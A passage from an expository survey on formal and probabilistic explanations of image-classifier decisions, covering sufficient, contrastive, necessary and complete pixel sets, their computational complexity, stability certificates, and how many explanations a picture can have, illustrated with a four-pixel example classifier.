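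Much of this difficulty comes from borderline cases, such as telling a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.8999. One can avoid them by accepting either answer when the probability is between δ − γ and δ. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, an earlier version of the work, show that one can then decide by drawing n random fillings and answering "yes" if the share that keeps the label is at least δ − γ/2. The probability of a wrong answer is at most e^(−nγ²/2). For γ = 0.1, 220 fillings limit it to one third and 922 limit it to 1%, however many pixels the picture has.

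Finding a small set of pixels remains hard even when sufficiency is required only with high probability. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of pixels and α is any fixed number between 0 and 1. Returning the whole image already achieves a factor of d, so this result rules out any substantially better guarantee in polynomial time.

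The proof turns a logical formula into a classifier. Suppose the formula has 10 variables and δ is 0.9. The classifier's input has seven pixels for each variable, 70 in total, and a separate row of 10,000 pixels. A variable counts as true only if all seven of its pixels are 1. The label is positive if the formula is true or if every pixel in the row is 1. The image to explain has every pixel set to 1.

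- If some combination of values makes the formula true, one can fix the pixels of the variables that should be true and leave the others free. Seven random pixels are all 1 only once in 128 cases, so every other variable comes out false with probability above 0.9. At most 70 fixed pixels are enough.
- If the formula can never be true, only the row can produce a positive label. Leaving even one of its pixels free lowers the probability to 1/2, so all 10,000 must stay fixed.

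An algorithm that always found a set anywhere near the smallest size would therefore determine whether the formula can be true, and no fast method for that is known. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result and does not make the task impossible in practice. However, a tool cannot promise a nearly smallest set for every network. They conjecture that the same limits apply to Anchors for many ways of drawing the fillings.

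### Fillings from realistic images

If each filled-in pixel is drawn independently, almost every random picture looks like static. A probability of 0.95 then describes the network's behaviour on fragments of a photograph surrounded by static. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions versions of the rate-distortion method that use distributions closer to the data. Using such a distribution changes what the probability means, and there are two ways to do it.

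One can draw a real picture and paste the fixed pixel values onto it, or draw only from real pictures that already have those values. The choice matters when pixels are correlated. Suppose a classifier's output depends only on pixel c, and c and d are equal in every real picture. Drawing only from pictures with d = 1 always gives c = 1, so {d} scores 1 although the output does not depend on d. Pasting d = 1 onto a random picture leaves c unchanged, so {d} scores only 1/2 if c is 1 in half of the pictures. But half of the pasted pictures then have c = 0 and d = 1, which never occurs in a real picture.

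Pasting corresponds to an interventional value function for Shapley scores, so it suits questions about the classifier. Drawing from matching pictures corresponds to a conditional value function, so it suits questions about prediction.

Matching pictures are also hard to obtain. A collection of photographs is unlikely to contain a second one with exactly the same values at 500 chosen pixels, so a generator has to produce the matches, and the probability then depends on the generator too.

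*Hard to Explain* (2024) is about the computational hardness of explanations restricted to in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that resemble the data. A small example shows how this restriction can make explanations harder to check. Suppose the label is the value of a single pixel p, so the classifier is trivial to explain without the restriction. Suppose also that a detector accepts a picture as realistic if p is 1 or if some logical formula over the other pixels is true. For a picture with p = 1, the empty set of pixels guarantees the label over all realistic pictures exactly when the formula can never be true. Checking an explanation of this classifier is therefore as hard as checking whether the formula can ever be true.

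In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) use real fillings for classifiers of point clouds, which represent three-dimensional objects as sets of points. They keep some regions of an object and replace the others with pieces of similar size from 32 training objects. Each piece looks plausible, but the pieces may not fit together. The tool searches for the smallest group of regions that preserves the label with a required probability. On the ModelNet40 collection, its groups preserved the label of a PointMLP network in an average of 87% of the random fillings, compared with 59% for Anchors. With the PointNet network, the figures were 90% and 83%, and on a second collection the two tools were almost equal.

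To save time, when a group fails the test, the tool also discards every smaller group inside it. This is safe only if adding regions never turns a sufficient group into an insufficient one, which isn't true of the four-pixel classifier. With a threshold of 0.7, {a, b} passes but {a, b, d} fails, so testing {a, b, d} first would eliminate {a, b}. Xing and Lagniez acknowledge that without this assumption, their check for minimality only shows that no single region can be removed. They also warn against treating the result as causal evidence or a safety certificate.

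### Certificates of stability

Another line of work uses probability to test whether a set of pixels keeps its label as more of the original image appears. The hidden pixels are always 0, and only the choice of which ones to reveal varies.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* obtains an exact guarantee by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier averages the original's class probabilities over random copies of the picture. In each copy, every visible feature is kept with probability λ and otherwise set to 0. Revealing one more feature affects only the fraction λ of copies that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than λ. If the winning class leads by g, revealing r features reduces the lead by at most 2λr, so the label cannot change while r is below g/(2λ).

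The lead is at most 1, so the guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) features, which is two when λ = 0.25. Certifying ten features would require λ to be 0.05 or less, and the original classifier would then receive on average at most one feature in twenty.

Smoothing can also change the label that needs explaining. For the four-pixel picture 1111 and λ = 1/2, the copies are spread equally over the 16 possible inputs. Only six of these inputs are positive, so the smoothed classifier labels the picture negative. A certificate for that label would be correct, but it would concern a different decision from the original classifier's.

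Jin and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and estimate the stability rate, the share of ways to reveal at most r more features that keep the label. The number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If one tests N independent random additions, the probability that the observed share is off by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2Nε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, this bound must not exceed 0.01. Solving for N gives ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 1,059.7, so 1,060 runs of the classifier are enough. Halving the error to 0.025 requires four times as many runs.

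They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, two per class. They divided each picture into 196 patches and took the 49 that an explanation method ranked highest. For vision models, sets from LIME and SHAP were more stable than sets from gradient methods, and all were more stable than random sets. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often improved stability with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was clearest for ResNets.

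A high stability rate guarantees less than the word "certificate" suggests. With 49 of 196 patches visible, there are about 10^15 ways to reveal up to ten more. Only 147 of these reveal a single patch, so all 147 could change the label without noticeably affecting the rate. The same limitation applies to the paper's shortcut, which certifies "hard" stability with an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence after 90 successful additions in a row. This result shows that at most 5% of additions change the label, but the paper defines hard stability as no additions changing it.

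The definition also compares each result with the label of the masked picture, which may differ from the original label. In the four-pixel example, the fully masked picture is negative, and revealing any single pixel leaves it negative. The empty set therefore has a stability rate of 1 for r = 1, although the label to explain is positive. One has to check separately that the set produces the original label.

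The 99% confidence applies to one set chosen in advance. If a tool tests 1,000 sets and reports the best one, some of its estimates may be wrong by more than 0.05, and the estimate for the reported set is especially likely to be too high. Being 99% confident in all 1,000 estimates at once requires 2,442 samples for each set.

### Partial explanations

None of these definitions requires the pixels to play any part in causing the label. Chockler and Halpern add this requirement in their definition of a partial explanation, which applies Halpern's theory to a set K of contexts with a probability for each. A set of pixels X is a partial explanation of a label with goodness (α, β) if it meets two conditions and no strict subset of it does:

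| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| Pr(SC2 holds, given that X = x and the label holds) ≥ α | Among pictures that have both these pixel values and this label, a share of at least α have a pixel from X in an actual cause of the label. |
| Pr([X ← x] label) ≥ β | Pasting the pixels in X onto a random picture produces the label with probability at least β. |

K must also contain at least one picture with these pixel values and this label. In the four-pixel example with all inputs equally likely, {a, b} has goodness (1, 3/4) and {c, d} has goodness (1, 1).

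The causal condition was redundant when X had to guarantee the label in every possible picture. It is not redundant when X only has to do so with high probability, because the pictures that satisfy one condition may fail the other. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a classifier that mostly counts zeros. In the version with eleven pixels, the label is 0 if an even number of the last ten pixels are 0, except that if all ten are 1, the first pixel must also be 0. Suppose 90% of pictures have an even number of zeros among the last ten pixels, and the first pixel is 0 half the time.

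Setting the first pixel to 0 produces the label 0 with probability 0.9. Leaving it free gives a probability just below 0.9, because of the exception. So with a threshold of 0.9, the first pixel is a minimal set under the sufficiency condition alone. But it belongs to an actual cause only when the other ten pixels are all 1. If all pictures with an even number of zeros are equally likely, this happens in one out of 512 pictures where the label and the first pixel are both 0. The sufficiency score is therefore 0.9, while the causal score is about 0.002. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived, but a large imbalance between labels can raise the sufficiency score in the same way.

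### Explaining "no tumour"

When a classifier labels a brain scan "tumour", one can explain the label by pointing to a region of the scan. A scan without a tumour has no such region, and Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that no existing tool could explain the absence. The tools they had in mind rank the pixels and build a set from the highest-ranked ones. A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so all pixels matter equally for the label "no tumour" and no ranking is obvious.

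The definition of partial explanation applies unchanged to absence, but it can produce a useless answer when tumours are rare. Suppose 1% of the scans in the distribution are labelled "tumour". Pasting one ordinary pixel onto a random scan gives "no tumour" about 99% of the time, because almost every scan already has that label. The causal score can be high too, since changing this pixel together with certain others would make a tumour seem to appear. A single pixel can therefore be a partial explanation with high α and β, although nobody would accept it as a reason to believe there is no tumour.

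The empty set also keeps the label in 99% of cases, so without the causal condition it would be the only minimal set at any threshold up to 0.99. The causal condition excludes the empty set because it contains no part of a cause, but one pixel is enough to satisfy the condition.

Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. Suppose that 30% of these patients have a tumour, that it is equally likely to be at any of 30 sites, and that normal pixels at a site exclude a tumour there. Fixing normal pixels at k sites then leaves a (30 − k)% probability of "tumour". A β of 0.99 therefore requires normal pixels at 29 sites, compared with none in the general population. An explanation that covers so many sites resembles a thorough examination of the scan.

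They also describe ways to get shorter explanations. Lowering β to 0.9 in this calculation reduces the number of sites from 29 to 20. If some sites are more likely than others, a lower β lets the explanation focus on the most suspicious ones, as a radiologist might when explaining the decision to a colleague. Another way is to restrict K to scans in which all unsuspicious regions are white or another neutral colour.

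Another proposal uses medical knowledge about the minimum size of tumours. If no tumour is smaller than a certain size, a net of normal pixels with gaps below that size rules out a tumour anywhere in the scan. For a scan of 200 by 200 pixels and tumours at least 11 pixels wide, every tenth pixel in each direction would be enough, which is 400 of the 40,000 pixels. However, a classifier that responds to a scanner artefact could still label a scan with a normal net "tumour", so one would still have to test the net on the classifier.

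All of these remedies make the explanation depend on the analyst's choices. The same scan and classifier can yield an explanation of one pixel, 20 sites or 29 sites, depending on the population and the thresholds. This is partly intended, because Halpern defines explanations relative to what the person asking considers possible. A doctor who already suspects a tumour is asking a different question from someone screening the general population. Another analyst can also scrutinise the population by drawing scans from it and repeating the calculation.

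Restricting K to suspicious regions is riskier, because it assumes part of the answer. If the classifier also relies on a mark at the edge of the scan, and the analyst whitens that edge in every context, tests within K cannot detect the mark's influence. The white areas may themselves bias the network towards one label, as masking did for the brain scans of Sridhar and colleagues. The explanation would then describe what a radiologist considers relevant, even if the classifier used other features.

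## Necessary pixels, contrast and completeness

Sufficient pixels produce a label, but they do not show what would change it, because the rest of the picture may produce the same label without them. In the four-pixel example, c and d guarantee a positive label, but the label stays positive when they are masked. Researchers have therefore also defined explanations that identify which pixels would have to change for the label to change, and have tried to combine the two kinds. When sufficiency means an exact guarantee, the explanations of either kind determine those of the other. This does not hold when sufficient pixels only have to produce the label on a masked background.

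### Contrastive explanations and their duality with abductive ones

An abductive explanation answers a question such as "Why did I get the loan?", while a contrastive one answers "Why didn't I get the loan?" The examples come from Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. Applied to a picture v, their definition calls a set Y of pixels a contrastive explanation if it meets this condition and no strict subset of it does:

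for some picture x: x_i = v_i for all pixels i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

In the four-pixel example, the contrastive explanations are the same sets as the actual causes under Halpern's definition: {c}, {a, d} and {b, d}. Each of them shares a pixel with each abductive explanation:

| Contrastive explanation | Shared with {c, d} | Shared with {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| {c} | c | c |
| {a, d} | d | a |
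| {b, d} | d | b |

No other minimal set does this. A set that intersects both {c, d} and {a, b, c} must contain either c, or d together with a or b. The reverse also holds, because a set that intersects all three contrastive explanations must contain c, and either d or both a and b.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove in general that the contrastive explanations of a label are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its abductive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Their proof relies on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. A shorter proof uses the fact, stated in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), that changing a set of pixels can change the label exactly when the pixels outside it do not guarantee the label. If a set of pixels X guarantees the label, no change outside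 X can alter the label, so every contrastive explanation must include a pixel from X. Conversely, if X shares a pixel with every contrastive explanation, the pixels outside X contain no contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot alter the label, and X guarantees it.

The duality helps explain why abductive explanations are so large. In the earlier calculation for a digit of 784 pixels, altering any 200 pixels could cancel the network's lead and change the label. An abductive explanation must include at least one pixel from every such group, so it can leave out at most 199 pixels.

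It also provides a way to find the smallest abductive explanation, which one can try on the four-pixel classifier:

1. Start with no fixed pixels. A solver finds the negative picture 1101, which gives the contrastive explanation {c}.
2. Fix c, the smallest set that meets {c}. The solver finds 0110, which gives {a, d}.
3. Fix a and c, one of the smallest sets that meet both. The solver finds 1010, which gives {b, d}.
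4. Fix c and d, the smallest set that meets all three. The solver finds no negative picture, so {c, d} guarantees the label, and no smaller set can.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing contrastive sets first is often more efficient than searching for a smallest explanation directly, although finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. The advantage shrinks when there are very many contrastive sets, as in the digit calculation.

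### Possible and guaranteed changes

A contrastive explanation shows only that some new values for its pixels would change the label. In a photograph, those values might form an adversarial pattern that no human would notice, so a person might not consider the pixels important. One response is to explain labels using concepts instead of pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for concepts whose erasure changes a network's prediction.

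A contrastive explanation also does not show what happens if other pixels change as well. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It lists the pixels to change, their new values and any pixels to leave unchanged, and it guarantees a different label whatever values the remaining pixels take. In the four-pixel example, setting c to 0 and leaving d at 1 guarantees a negative label for all values of a and b. Setting a and d to 0 guarantees it for all values of b and c. The pixels to leave unchanged come from an abductive explanation of the changed picture. For 1101, that explanation is {c, d}, and since c was changed, d is the pixel to leave unchanged.

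All these explanations concern one picture. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also considers a global version, a set of features whose values can be changed to give any input a different label. The set {c, d} is global because, for any values of a and b, some values of c and d make the label positive and others make it negative. The set {c} is not global, because changing c in 1110 does not change the label.

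### Necessary pixels and a mistaken equivalence

For photographs, Kelly and Chockler replace "some change" with masking. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels X that satisfies

EXN1: (M, u₁) ⊨ [X ← 0] (O = 0),

where u₁ is the context in which the whole picture is visible. Masking X thus changes the label while everything else keeps its original value. In the four-pixel example these are the contrastive explanations again, because 0 is the only alternative to 1. In a photograph, every necessary explanation contains a contrastive one, but the change in a contrastive explanation may require values other than the masking value.

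The paper's Lemma 4.7 states that contrastive explanations are equivalent to single-context explanations, the minimal sets of pixels that produce the label when all other pixels are masked. The four-pixel example contradicts this. Its contrastive explanations are {c}, {a, d} and {b, d}, its single-context explanations are {a, b} and {c, d}, and no set appears in both lists. A user who took {a, b} to be the pixels that would have to change to alter the label could mask both and still get a positive label.

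The proof equates both contrastive and single-context explanations with actual causes, but contrastive explanations are causes of the original picture's label, while single-context explanations are causes of the fully masked picture not getting that label. The lemma holds if one asks the contrastive question about the masked picture, since the minimal changes that make 0000 positive are to a and b or to c and d.

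The paper uses this lemma to conclude that recognising a contrastive explanation is co-NP-complete. With one masking value, the problem is in co-NP for the same reason as with single-context explanations. If pixels can take any value, even deciding whether some change to the set alters the label is an NP problem. Recognising a contrastive explanation then combines an NP condition with a co-NP condition, as it does for abductive explanations.

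Another of the paper's lemmas is sound: if a classifier is monotonic, every single-context explanation shares a pixel with every necessary explanation. Without monotonicity, the two can be disjoint, as {a, b} and {c} are. A tool that displays pixels that are sufficient on a masked background may therefore omit every pixel of a necessary explanation.

### Complete explanations

A complete explanation satisfies both conditions. Its pixels produce the original label when everything else is masked, masking them in the original picture changes the label, and no strict subset does both. The table checks five sets:

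| Set | Only this set visible | Only this set masked | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c, d} | 0011, positive | 1100, positive | no |
| {a, b, d} | 1101, negative | 0010, negative | no |
| {a, b, c} | 1110, positive | 0001, negative | yes |
| {a, c, d} | 1011, positive | 0100, negative | yes |
| {b, c, d} | 0111, positive | 1000, negative | yes |

The set {c, d} fails because masking d lets a and b restore the label. Adding a or b to the set fixes this. In {a, c, d}, however, a is included only because masking it stops a and b from restoring the label; it does not help c and d produce the label. A display of the three pixels does not show that a plays a different role from c and d.

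Merging a sufficient set with a necessary one can give a set that does not produce the label. For example, {a, b, d} combines the single-context explanation {a, b} with the necessary explanation {a, d}, but d cancels the effect of a and b.

Kelly and Chockler write that complete explanations always exist because the whole picture is one candidate. This holds only if the fully masked picture has a different label from the original, which they do not assume. If a classifier gave a photograph and every masked version of it the same label, the photograph would have no complete explanation.

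The label a classifier gives an image after a complete explanation is masked can be informative. In one image the label changes from "ladybug" to "leaf beetle", and in another from "colobus" to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The highlighted pixels in the colobus image lie around the muzzle, and the researchers conclude that ResNet50 relies on the muzzle to tell the two species apart. MobileNet had wrongly labelled a further image "ox", and masking changed the label to "moped".

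### Matching the original confidence

Neither condition depends on the network's confidence. Kelly and Chockler therefore call a sufficient set δ-confident if the network's confidence on it is at least δ times its confidence c on the original picture. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the confidence on the set must be at least 0.3. For complete explanations, the definition also applies this threshold to the new label that appears after masking, but the published algorithm checks only the confidence on the visible pixels.

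A 1-complete explanation is a complete explanation with exactly the original confidence. The adjustment pixels are those that one adds to a complete explanation to get there. They can raise the confidence or lower it, as the earlier photograph of a washbasin shows:

| Pixels visible to ResNet50 | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| whole photograph | washbasin | 0.6 |
| sufficient pixels | washbasin | 0.04 |
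| complete explanation | washbasin | 0.757 |
| everything except the complete explanation | toilet seat | not given |
| complete explanation and adjustment pixels | washbasin | 0.6 |

The last set covers 82% of the photograph. Its adjustment pixels lower the confidence, although the network also labels them "washbasin" on their own.

The researchers ran such tests with three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and the transformer Swin-T) on three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. They ranked the pixels with ReX, LIME or Grad-CAM and added them in order:

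| Ranking | Pixels sufficient for the label | Pixels needed to match the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

The number of pixels needed to obtain the label varies far more between rankings than the number needed to match the confidence. The standard deviations in the last column are around 30% of the picture, so the differences between 53, 54 and 59% are small compared with the variation between pictures.

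These percentages probably overstate how much evidence the network needs. The algorithm adds pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. If one more pixel raises the confidence from 0.599 to 0.602, the search misses 0.6 and continues, possibly for a long time. The complete explanation of the washbasin already exceeds the original confidence, and most of the 82% may only bring it back to exactly 0.6. Requiring at least the original confidence would be easier to interpret.

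The sufficient pixels determine which label comes first on a masked background, but they don't explain the network's confidence in the original picture. If a system sends every picture with a confidence below 0.5 to a human, it would accept the washbasin photograph at 0.6 but send the version with only the sufficient pixels, at 0.04, to a human. A user who sees only these pixels could easily assume that they account for the automatic decision. A display of sufficient pixels should therefore include both confidence values.

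However, part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.6 may come from the unfamiliar look of an almost entirely masked picture, so the gap does not measure the evidence in the hidden pixels.

### Probabilities of sufficiency and necessity

One can also measure both properties by degree. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use two conditional probabilities over a chosen distribution of inputs. For a set of pixel values,

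- the probability of sufficiency is the share of inputs with these values that have the label;
- the probability of necessity is the share of inputs with the label that have these values.

They compare these to precision and recall, the standard measures of how often a test's positive results are right and what share of true cases it finds. The precision that Anchors requires of its rules is a probability of sufficiency.

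If all 16 inputs of the four-pixel classifier are equally likely, fixing c and d at 1 has a sufficiency of 1. Four of the six positive inputs have these values, so the necessity is 2/3. Yet masking c and d in 1111 does not change the label. The probability of necessity measures the share of inputs with a given label that an explanation covers, whereas EXN1 concerns what would happen to this particular picture if pixels were masked. The two abductive explanations together cover five of the six positive inputs. The sixth, 1100, is positive through a rule that requires d to be 0.

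Watson and colleagues consider sufficiency the main quantity of interest in most applications, whether for the original label or an alternative one. They use necessity mainly to help choose the threshold for sufficiency, because a stricter threshold excludes more explanations and leaves more of the positive inputs uncovered.

*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Judea Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, the probability that an outcome would occur with a cause and would not occur without it. Its regions are sets of input values, not parts of a picture. The method draws one input from inside a region and another from outside, and calculates the probability that the first gives the target output and the second does not. When the region is the set of inputs where c and d are both 1, every input in the region gives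 the target output and 10 of the 12 inputs outside it do not, so the probability is 5/6. Because the two inputs are drawn independently, this number describes the classifier as a whole and not the effect of changing one picture.

The method learns regions with curved boundaries. On four tabular datasets, these regions scored between 0.750 and 0.988, and the best competing method scored between 0.720 and 0.966. The competing methods were given a fixed range of outputs to predict, while the new method selected its own. The researchers did not test it on images, and in its present form it would not scale to them, because such a boundary for a 224 by 224 colour image has about 11 billion coefficients.

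### One objective for both

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, work with the average output when some pixels are fixed and the others vary at random. A set S is ε-sufficient if fixing S brings this average within ε of the original output. It is ε-necessary if fixing everything except S leaves the average within ε of the baseline, which is the average with nothing fixed. To find a small set with both properties, they minimise

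α × (distance from the original output with S fixed) + (1 − α) × (distance from the baseline with only the other pixels fixed),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In the four-pixel example with equally likely inputs, the original output is 1 and the baseline is 3/8:

| Set S | Distance from original output | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| {c} | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| {a, c} or {b, c} | 1/4 | 1/8 |
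| {c, d} | 0 | 3/8 |
| {a, b, c}, {a, c, d} or {b, c, d} | 0 | 1/8 |

If at most two pixels are allowed, {c, d} is best when α is above 1/2, and {a, c} and {b, c} tie for best when α is between 0 and 1/2. If three pixels are allowed, the three complete explanations are the best sets for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

The researchers also prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline, and if adding pixels to one of the sets never destroys its property. Suppose the second condition holds for the sufficient set and the two sets are disjoint. The pixels outside the necessary set then include the whole sufficient set, so fixing them must keep the average output close to the original. The definition of a necessary set requires the same average to be close to the baseline, which is impossible because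 ε is less than half the distance between the two.

In an experiment with a network trained to detect haemorrhages in brain scans, the sufficient and necessary sets differed visibly. The sufficient sets in the examples covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. In one scan, the sufficient set contained only bleeding in the left frontal lobe, while the necessary set covered bleeding on both sides. On 20 scans, none of the established heat-map methods in the comparison found necessary sets.

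Masking pixels that are necessary in this sense does not always change the label. When Bharti and colleagues masked all the bleeding in that scan, the output fell to about 0.64, the network's output for the average scan. If the threshold for a haemorrhage were 0.5, the label would stay the same.

Their experiment with photographs of faces shows that necessity depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. A set covering only the mouth was sufficient for the label "smiling". But when a generator filled in the mouth to match the rest of the face, it kept producing a smile, so the mouth was not necessary. The necessary sets also included dimples and eyes, and when the generator filled in these sets, half of the faces had no smile. The mouth alone was unnecessary because the rest of a face predicts a smile. The classifier might still drop the label if the mouth were painted grey.

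### Redundant evidence

If a photograph shows two sheep and either is enough for the label "sheep", neither is necessary. An explanation required to be necessary must therefore include pixels from both, and its size depends on how many sheep are in the picture. On this argument, necessity is the wrong requirement, because it rejects a good reason only because there is a second one. Halpern's definition of explanation gives the same result in the election example, where one vote was enough and each vote cast explained the victory.

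Such redundancy is common in at least one medical setting. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, studied networks that classify microscope slides of tissue by dividing them into small patches. They looked for separate groups of patches that each preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. With the search set to eight patches, 72.67% of the slides in a breast-cancer collection had at least two such groups, and about half had three or more. With the search set to 32 patches, the share with at least two fell to 29%.

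The argument is convincing if the user wants to know whether the picture contains good evidence for the label, but not if they want to know what the label depends on. A doctor who sees one haemorrhage highlighted may wrongly conclude that the network ignored the others. A sufficient set that leaves out a hospital's watermark does not show that the network would give the same label without it.

Li and Su keep both requirements and train the network together with a component that selects the evidence. On average across nine collections, removing the selected patches lowered the performance score by 0.176, compared with 0.033 for the patches that ordinary networks weighted most. Keeping only the selected patches did not lower the score. But this training produces a new network, so the selected patches do not explain the old network's decisions.

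Another option is to report the redundancy itself. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which deals with text, argues that an explanation should distinguish decisions that survive the removal of any single word from those that depend on one word, or on two words only in combination. To test a way of making this distinction, the paper planted invented words with known roles in the training data. The pattern expected for redundant words appeared in every redundant case, but also in 35 to 38% of the cases in which a single word decided the label.

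## Minimality and the existence of several explanations

When a picture contains redundant evidence, several sets of pixels can meet the same definition of an explanation. Requiring a set to be minimal removes unnecessary pixels but does not determine which of the sets to show. It can also produce sets so small that people recognise nothing in them.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

Without the requirement of minimality, the whole picture would be a valid explanation of every label, because fixing all the pixels fixes the label. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) adds that a sufficient set reveals more about a decision when it fixes fewer features. A sufficient set of 50 pixels guarantees the label for far more pictures than one of 500.

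A minimal set need not be the smallest, as {a, b, c} and {c, d} showed in the four-pixel example. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives another example, a network with three binary inputs. The first two inputs together form a minimal set that guarantees the label, but the third alone also guarantees it.

Abductive explanations of the same decision can differ greatly in size. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of 784 pixels positive if the first pixel is white or if all the other 783 are white. For an all-white picture, the first pixel alone is an abductive explanation. The other 783 pixels together are another, because freeing any one of them would allow the label to change.

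Finding a minimal set that guarantees the label takes one test per pixel, although each test can be slow. Finding the smallest is harder. Barceló and colleagues studied the question of whether any set of at most k features guarantees the label, for classifiers with binary features:

| Classifier | Checking one given set | Deciding whether a set of at most k features exists |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | fast |
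| Decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | fast | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | co-NP-complete | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

A smallest explanation is easy to find for a linear model because each pixel can lower the score by a fixed maximum amount, and these amounts add up. One can free the pixels with the smallest amounts first and stop just before the label could change. In a decision diagram, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so this method fails even though checking any given set of features is fast.

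Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, show that the smallest set remains hard to find when all other pixels take one fixed masking value. Deciding whether k pixels suffice is then NP-complete for ReLU networks. The limit on approximation that Wäldchen and colleagues proved for probabilistic explanations applies here too, so no fast method can guarantee a set close to the smallest size unless P = NP.

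One can still sometimes prove that an abductive explanation is close to the smallest size. Every abductive explanation shares a pixel with every contrastive one, so Bassan and Katz look for contrastive explanations of one or two pixels and calculate the fewest pixels that include at least one from each. In the four-pixel example, an abductive explanation needs at least two pixels to share one with each of {c}, {a, d} and {b, d}, so {a, b, c} is at most 1.5 times the smallest size.

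The method is less useful when no single pixel or pair of pixels can change the label. In the earlier calculation for a digit, cancelling the network's lead took about 200 pixels, so the lower bound would be zero.

For their tool FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues instead measure how far its explanation can be, at worst, from a minimal one. A distance of zero would show that the explanation is minimal, but not that it is the smallest.

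### How many explanations a picture has

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a theorem by Emanuel Sperner to put an upper limit on the number of explanations. No minimal set can contain another, so a picture with n pixels has at most as many explanations as there are ways to choose half of its pixels (rounded down if n is odd). A simple classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green reaches this limit, because every half of an all-green picture is an explanation. A picture with 49 pixels then has about 6 × 10^13 explanations. They all have the same size, so asking for the smallest does not select one either.

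To find out how many explanations real pictures have, the researchers built a tool called MULTEX. It uses the pixel ranking from ReX but searches many parts of the picture:

1. It reveals a circle at a random position and masks everything else.
2. If the network does not give the original label, it enlarges the circle, and then moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility.
3. Once the label appears, it removes pixels that are not needed, using the ranking.
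4. After several searches, it selects as many sets as it can without exceeding a chosen limit on their overlap.

They ran MULTEX with ResNet50 on three collections and allowed no overlap. They also tried a stricter version in which each set had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. The table gives the share of pictures with more than one explanation, calculated from their counts:

| Collection | Pictures | Same label | Same label and 90% of the confidence |
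|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,923 | 92% | 48% |
| VOC2012 | 1,449 | 80% | 36% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 84% | 45% |

On ImageNet, the search found an average of about 3.4 explanations without the confidence requirement and 1.7 with it. The true averages may be higher, since the search can miss explanations and does not count those that overlap.

An earlier study, *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), found fewer explanations. It divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures into 49 square patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept 90% of a VGG network's confidence. About 80% of the pictures had an explanation of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the area. The paper reports an average of 1.87 explanations per picture if they may not overlap, and 4.51 if two may share one patch.

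These averages do not fit the paper's breakdown, in which 79% of pictures have exactly one non-overlapping explanation, 15% have two, and 3% have three or four. That breakdown implies an average of about 1.2. When Chockler and colleagues ran the same tool on ResNet50, it found more than one explanation for about 30% of their ImageNet pictures. A typical picture therefore probably does not have two separate explanations under this definition, though a substantial minority do.

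Extra explanations can reveal faults that a single one would not show. MULTEX found three explanations for a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "racket". Two of them included part of the tennis racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third showed part of the player's shorts and had a slightly higher confidence of 0.25.

### One explanation, all of them, their union or their intersection

If a picture has several explanations, a tool can show one, list them all, or merge them. Each choice makes a different claim, as the abductive explanations of the four-pixel example show:

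| What the user sees | Pixels | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation | {c, d} | These pixels guarantee the label. |
| All explanations | {c, d} and {a, b, c} | Every set that guarantees the label contains at least one of these. |
| Union | {a, b, c, d} | Each of these pixels belongs to some explanation. |
| Intersection | {c} | These are the pixels that can change the label on their own. |

The claim about the intersection also follows from the link with contrastive explanations. A pixel that can change the label on its own is a contrastive explanation, so every abductive explanation contains it. If a pixel cannot change the label on its own, the other pixels guarantee the label, so they contain an abductive explanation without it. The intersection is therefore useful for finding fragile decisions, but it is usually not sufficient for the label. In the example, c alone does not guarantee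 the label.

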